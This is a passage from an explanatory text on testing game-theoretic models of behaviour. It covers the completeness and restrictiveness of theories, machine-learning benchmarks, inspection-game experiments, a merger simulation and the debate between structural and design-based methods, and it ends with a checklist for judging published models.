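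A theory may also score well because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains as a test on made-up data. Suppose that two theories each capture 75% of the predictable variation in real choices, but in data sets drawn at random the first captures 70% and the second only 20%. The first theory's fit to real choices is then weak evidence for it, while the second's reflects something specific to how people behave. Quantal response equilibrium with unrestricted errors would fail this test, since it can match nearly any made-up data.

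*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests looking for theories that no rival beats on both measures, but notes an apparent trade-off between them. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) lowers a theory's completeness if many of its possible parameter values fit badly. This penalises a theory that predicts well only after the researcher has chosen its parameters to fit the data.

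### Learning from a theory's mistakes

Fudenberg and Liang (2017), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, used held-out games to improve a theory as well as to test it. They tried to predict the most common choice in games with three actions per player. They started with a model in which everyone is a level-1 player and compared it with a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions about a game) that a computer learned from data.

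In nine of the 86 laboratory games, the tree was right and the level-1 model was wrong. In one of these, the first action paid 0, 35 or 100, depending on what the other player did, and the second paid 55, 40 or 20. The first paid more on average (45 against 38), but 65% of people chose the second. In all nine, people preferred an action whose payoffs were slightly lower on average but varied less.

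Fudenberg and Liang therefore added risk aversion to the level-1 model by raising every payoff to a power, which they estimated at 0.625. In this example, the average becomes 9.0 for the first action and 9.6 for the second, so the model now predicts the right choice. They then collected data on 200 games with random payoffs and another 200 that a computer had selected as games where the revised model was likely to fail. The table shows how often each method predicted the most common action.

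| Method | Laboratory games | Random games | Games selected to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Level-1 | 72% | 87% | 36% |
| Level-1 with risk aversion | 79% | 92% | 38% |
| Decision tree | 77% | 86% | 67% |

The improvement in the laboratory games is weak evidence for risk aversion, because Fudenberg and Liang got the idea from those games. The random games are a better test, and risk aversion helped there too.

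In the hard games, a simple version of the tree looked for a Nash equilibrium that was better for both players than any other. This rule alone was right 65% of the time. Across all 486 games, at least one of the two rules was right in 445, or 92%, while the better rule alone was right in 68%. Choosing the right rule for each game would therefore predict play far better than using either rule throughout. Fudenberg and Liang trained a computer to make this choice, and it predicted better than either rule alone.

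They also paid people to guess what most players would choose. The most popular guess predicted play better than either rule. Passengers' guesses about what other passengers do might likewise be a cheap benchmark for a model of fare dodging.

### Neural networks as a standard

A neural network can serve as a flexible standard when a lookup table can't. It is a computer program with thousands of numbers that are adjusted until its predictions match the data. For games, its input is the payoff table and its output is the predicted share of people who choose each action. It needs no assumptions about beliefs or equilibrium, and it can make predictions for games that were not in the data.

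Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, trained such a network on 93,460 choices by 4,673 people. Each person played up to 20 games with two actions per player, against a new partner each time and without learning the results. The 2,416 games came from 1,208 payoff tables, each played from both sides.

Zhu and colleagues measured completeness on a scale where random guessing scores 0% and the network scores 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A level-1 model with logit errors and risk aversion, using the same parameters for every game, scored 82%.

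Small neural networks then adjusted the behavioural model's parameters for each game. Completeness rose to 96% with two steps of reasoning and with both a player's own errors and the errors they expect from others varying between games. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well raised it only to 97%. The older model's main fault was therefore its assumption that people are equally precise in every game.

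Zhu and colleagues built an index of game complexity to find out what makes people less precise. The index uses features of the payoff table, such as how many steps of reasoning a player needs to find the equilibrium. They tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. People took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games with higher scores, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24. The index therefore explains only about 5% or 6% of the variation between games in either measure.

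The study left out games whose only equilibrium is mixed, including the ticket game. It also defines 100% completeness as the performance of one network, so every other model's completeness would fall if someone trained a better network.

d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, show how hard it can be to interpret a network that predicts well. An earlier network, GameNet, had one part for people who don't reason about others and another for people who do. d'Eon and colleagues proved that the first part could secretly do strategic reasoning too, so a researcher could not tell from GameNet how much of people's behaviour was strategic.

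d'Eon and colleagues' own network prevents this by first reducing each pair of payoffs to a single number, such as the player's own payoff or the sum of the two. With so little information, the non-strategic part of the network can't both work out what the other player will do and find the best response. They tested the network on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 studies. By itself, the non-strategic part predicted worse than a two-parameter cognitive hierarchy model. With one level of strategic reasoning added, it predicted about as well as GameNet.

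These results support the older theory, since explaining people's choices seems to require assuming that they reason strategically to some extent. But adding a second or third level of reasoning made the predictions worse, perhaps because the model began to fit noise in the data.

Networks are most useful for showing how much a theory misses and in which games. They can't replace estimation in the field, because they need the payoff table as an input. A network trained on these experiments could predict how often people dodge a fare of 2 when the fine is 20, but only if we assume that passengers care only about the money. It could not estimate from ticket records how much passengers mind being caught.

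### Predicting the effect of a heavier punishment

Governments and firms usually want to know what would happen under a new rule. The inspection experiments in Leipzig tested this, and both *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) and Rauhut and Junker analysed them. Participants first earned money in a quiz, so thieves were taking money that others had worked for. One experiment began with the light punishment and the other with the heavy one, to separate the effect of punishment from that of practice.

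The table gives the range that contained the middle half of the rates across rounds. The logit predictions assume that payoffs equal points and that precision is 0.2.

| | Light punishment | Heavy punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Thefts** | | |
| Nash prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Logit prediction | 59% | 28% |
| Observed, light punishment first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Observed, heavy punishment first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
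| **Inspections** | | |
| Nash prediction | 83% | 20% |
| Logit prediction | 54% | 39% |
| Observed, light punishment first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Observed, heavy punishment first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

Theft fell by about 20 percentage points under the heavier punishment in both experiments. Inspections fell by 10 to 17 points, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts a fall of 63.

The logit model predicts the direction of both changes, but it forecasts theft poorly when its precision is estimated from the first half of each experiment and used to predict the second. In the experiment that began with the light punishment, the first half suggests a precision of about 0.2. The forecast for inspections would have been about right, but thefts were well above the predicted 28%. In the other experiment, the first half suggests a precision of only about 0.01, because theft was close to 50% even though it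 was a bad bet. The forecast would have been almost no change under the light punishment, but theft rose by 20 points.

Slow learning may explain part of this. Rauhut compared the choices with a model in which people respond to the average of what they have seen, and concluded that people learn only slowly in this game. Rauhut and Junker simulated players whose decisions were roughly half calculation and half chance, and the simulation matched the observed rates well. But they chose that proportion after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new data.

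Weibull would ask whether the participants cared about something besides points. For their behaviour to match Nash equilibrium, inspectors would have to value a catch at about 8 points under the light punishment and 11 under the heavy one, if we take the middle of each range and average the two experiments. Thieves would have to experience a punishment of 6 points as 9, and one of 25 points as only 12. Inspectors might enjoy imposing a heavier penalty, but it is hard to see why losing 25 points should feel only slightly worse than losing 6. Errors or slow learning are more plausible explanations.

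Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the opposite change, a larger reward to inspectors for a catch, with 200 new participants. Nash equilibrium predicts less theft and no change in inspections. Theft did fall, but inspections rose. The logit model predicts both changes. In the ticket game with a precision of 0.2, for example, doubling the value of a catch to 10 reduces dodging from 17% to 15% and raises inspections from 49% to 53%. Across the two experiments, each side responded to the other side's incentives, as Nash equilibrium predicts, but also to its own, which is the main effect that Nash equilibrium misses here.

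### Comparing a forecast with what happened

Outside the laboratory, other things usually change along with the rule. In *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, Craig Peters (2006) examined five mergers between US airlines in the 1980s. He estimated passengers' demand from data collected before each merger and assumed that airlines set fares in a Nash equilibrium. He then calculated how fares should change when two competitors became one firm, and compared these predictions with the actual changes.

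The model correctly predicted that fares would rise after all five mergers, but its predictions of how much were often far off. When Continental merged with People Express, a low-fare airline, the model predicted a rise of about 6% and fares rose by about 29%. For Northwest and Republic, it predicted about 20% and the actual rise was about 7%. Peters traced much of the error to changes in the airlines' costs or in how they competed, both of which the simulation held fixed.

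An official using these forecasts would have been right to expect higher fares but wrong about which mergers would raise them most. The comparison still showed which assumptions to examine, and a good fit to pre-merger data could not have shown that.

### Structural models and research designs

Economists disagree about how much to rely on structural models, which describe the payoffs and beliefs behind people's behaviour and use them to predict what would happen under new conditions. Design-based researchers instead look for a comparison that directly shows the effect of a change, preferably where the change was assigned at random.

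Angrist and Pischke (2010) make the case for research design in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*. Suppose a tram operator doubles the fine on 20 lines chosen at random and leaves it unchanged on 20 others. If fare dodging is then 16% on the first group and 20% on the second, the operator has good evidence that the higher fine reduced it. This conclusion doesn't require assuming that passengers know the inspection rate or that inspectors are in equilibrium. Anyone can check how the operator chose the lines, but few readers can tell which of a structural model's many assumptions produced its answer. Two structural models may also fit the same records but make different predictions, and the data can't show which is right until somebody changes the fine.

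Nevo and Whinston (2010) defend structural models in *Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics* because the merger an official judges may differ from all earlier ones, so the official needs some theory to decide which lessons from them still apply. The tram operator has the same problem if it wants to triple the fine, or to double it on every line. During the trial, inspectors might move to the lines with the old fine because they expect to catch more people there. Dodging would then fall on those lines too, and the comparison would understate the effect of the fine. Once the higher fine applies everywhere, inspectors have nowhere to move and may check less. The trial can't show how much less, but a model of the inspectors' choices might.

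The two approaches work well together when a trial is used to test a model. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) estimated a model of parents' decisions about schooling without using any data from after the subsidy began. The model's predictions were close to the effects measured in a randomised trial, so the paper used it to compare subsidies that nobody had tried. The model treated each family separately, whereas a game model must also be tested on how well it predicts players' responses to each other.

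If the operator can test a question directly with a trial, they should generally trust the result over a model's prediction. For a fine that nobody has tried, a model that has correctly predicted the result of one trial is a much better guide than one that has only been fitted to old records.

### A checklist for judging a published model

- **What did the researchers hold back?** Predicting new people in the same game is easiest, a new game is harder, and a new rule is usually hardest. Check that the researchers did not revise the model after seeing the held-back data.
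- **How good is the score?** Look for a naive guess and a flexible model tested on the same data. A theory that is right 70% of the time may be excellent or useless.
- **Could the model have failed?** Count its adjustable numbers and the separate conditions it has to fit. Ask whether it would have fitted random data too.
- **Was the sample large enough?** If the researchers could not reject equilibrium, find out how big a departure they could have detected.
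- **Where do the payoffs come from?** If the model uses money alone, look for interviews, ratings or other evidence that people cared mainly about money.
- **Do the conclusions survive other assumptions about behaviour?** The researchers should report what happens if players make errors or have mistaken beliefs.
- **What does the forecast hold fixed?** List the costs, habits and other people's responses that might change with the rule.
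- **Who played?** Results from experts in a familiar game may not apply to beginners, and first choices in an online experiment may not apply to people with years of practice.
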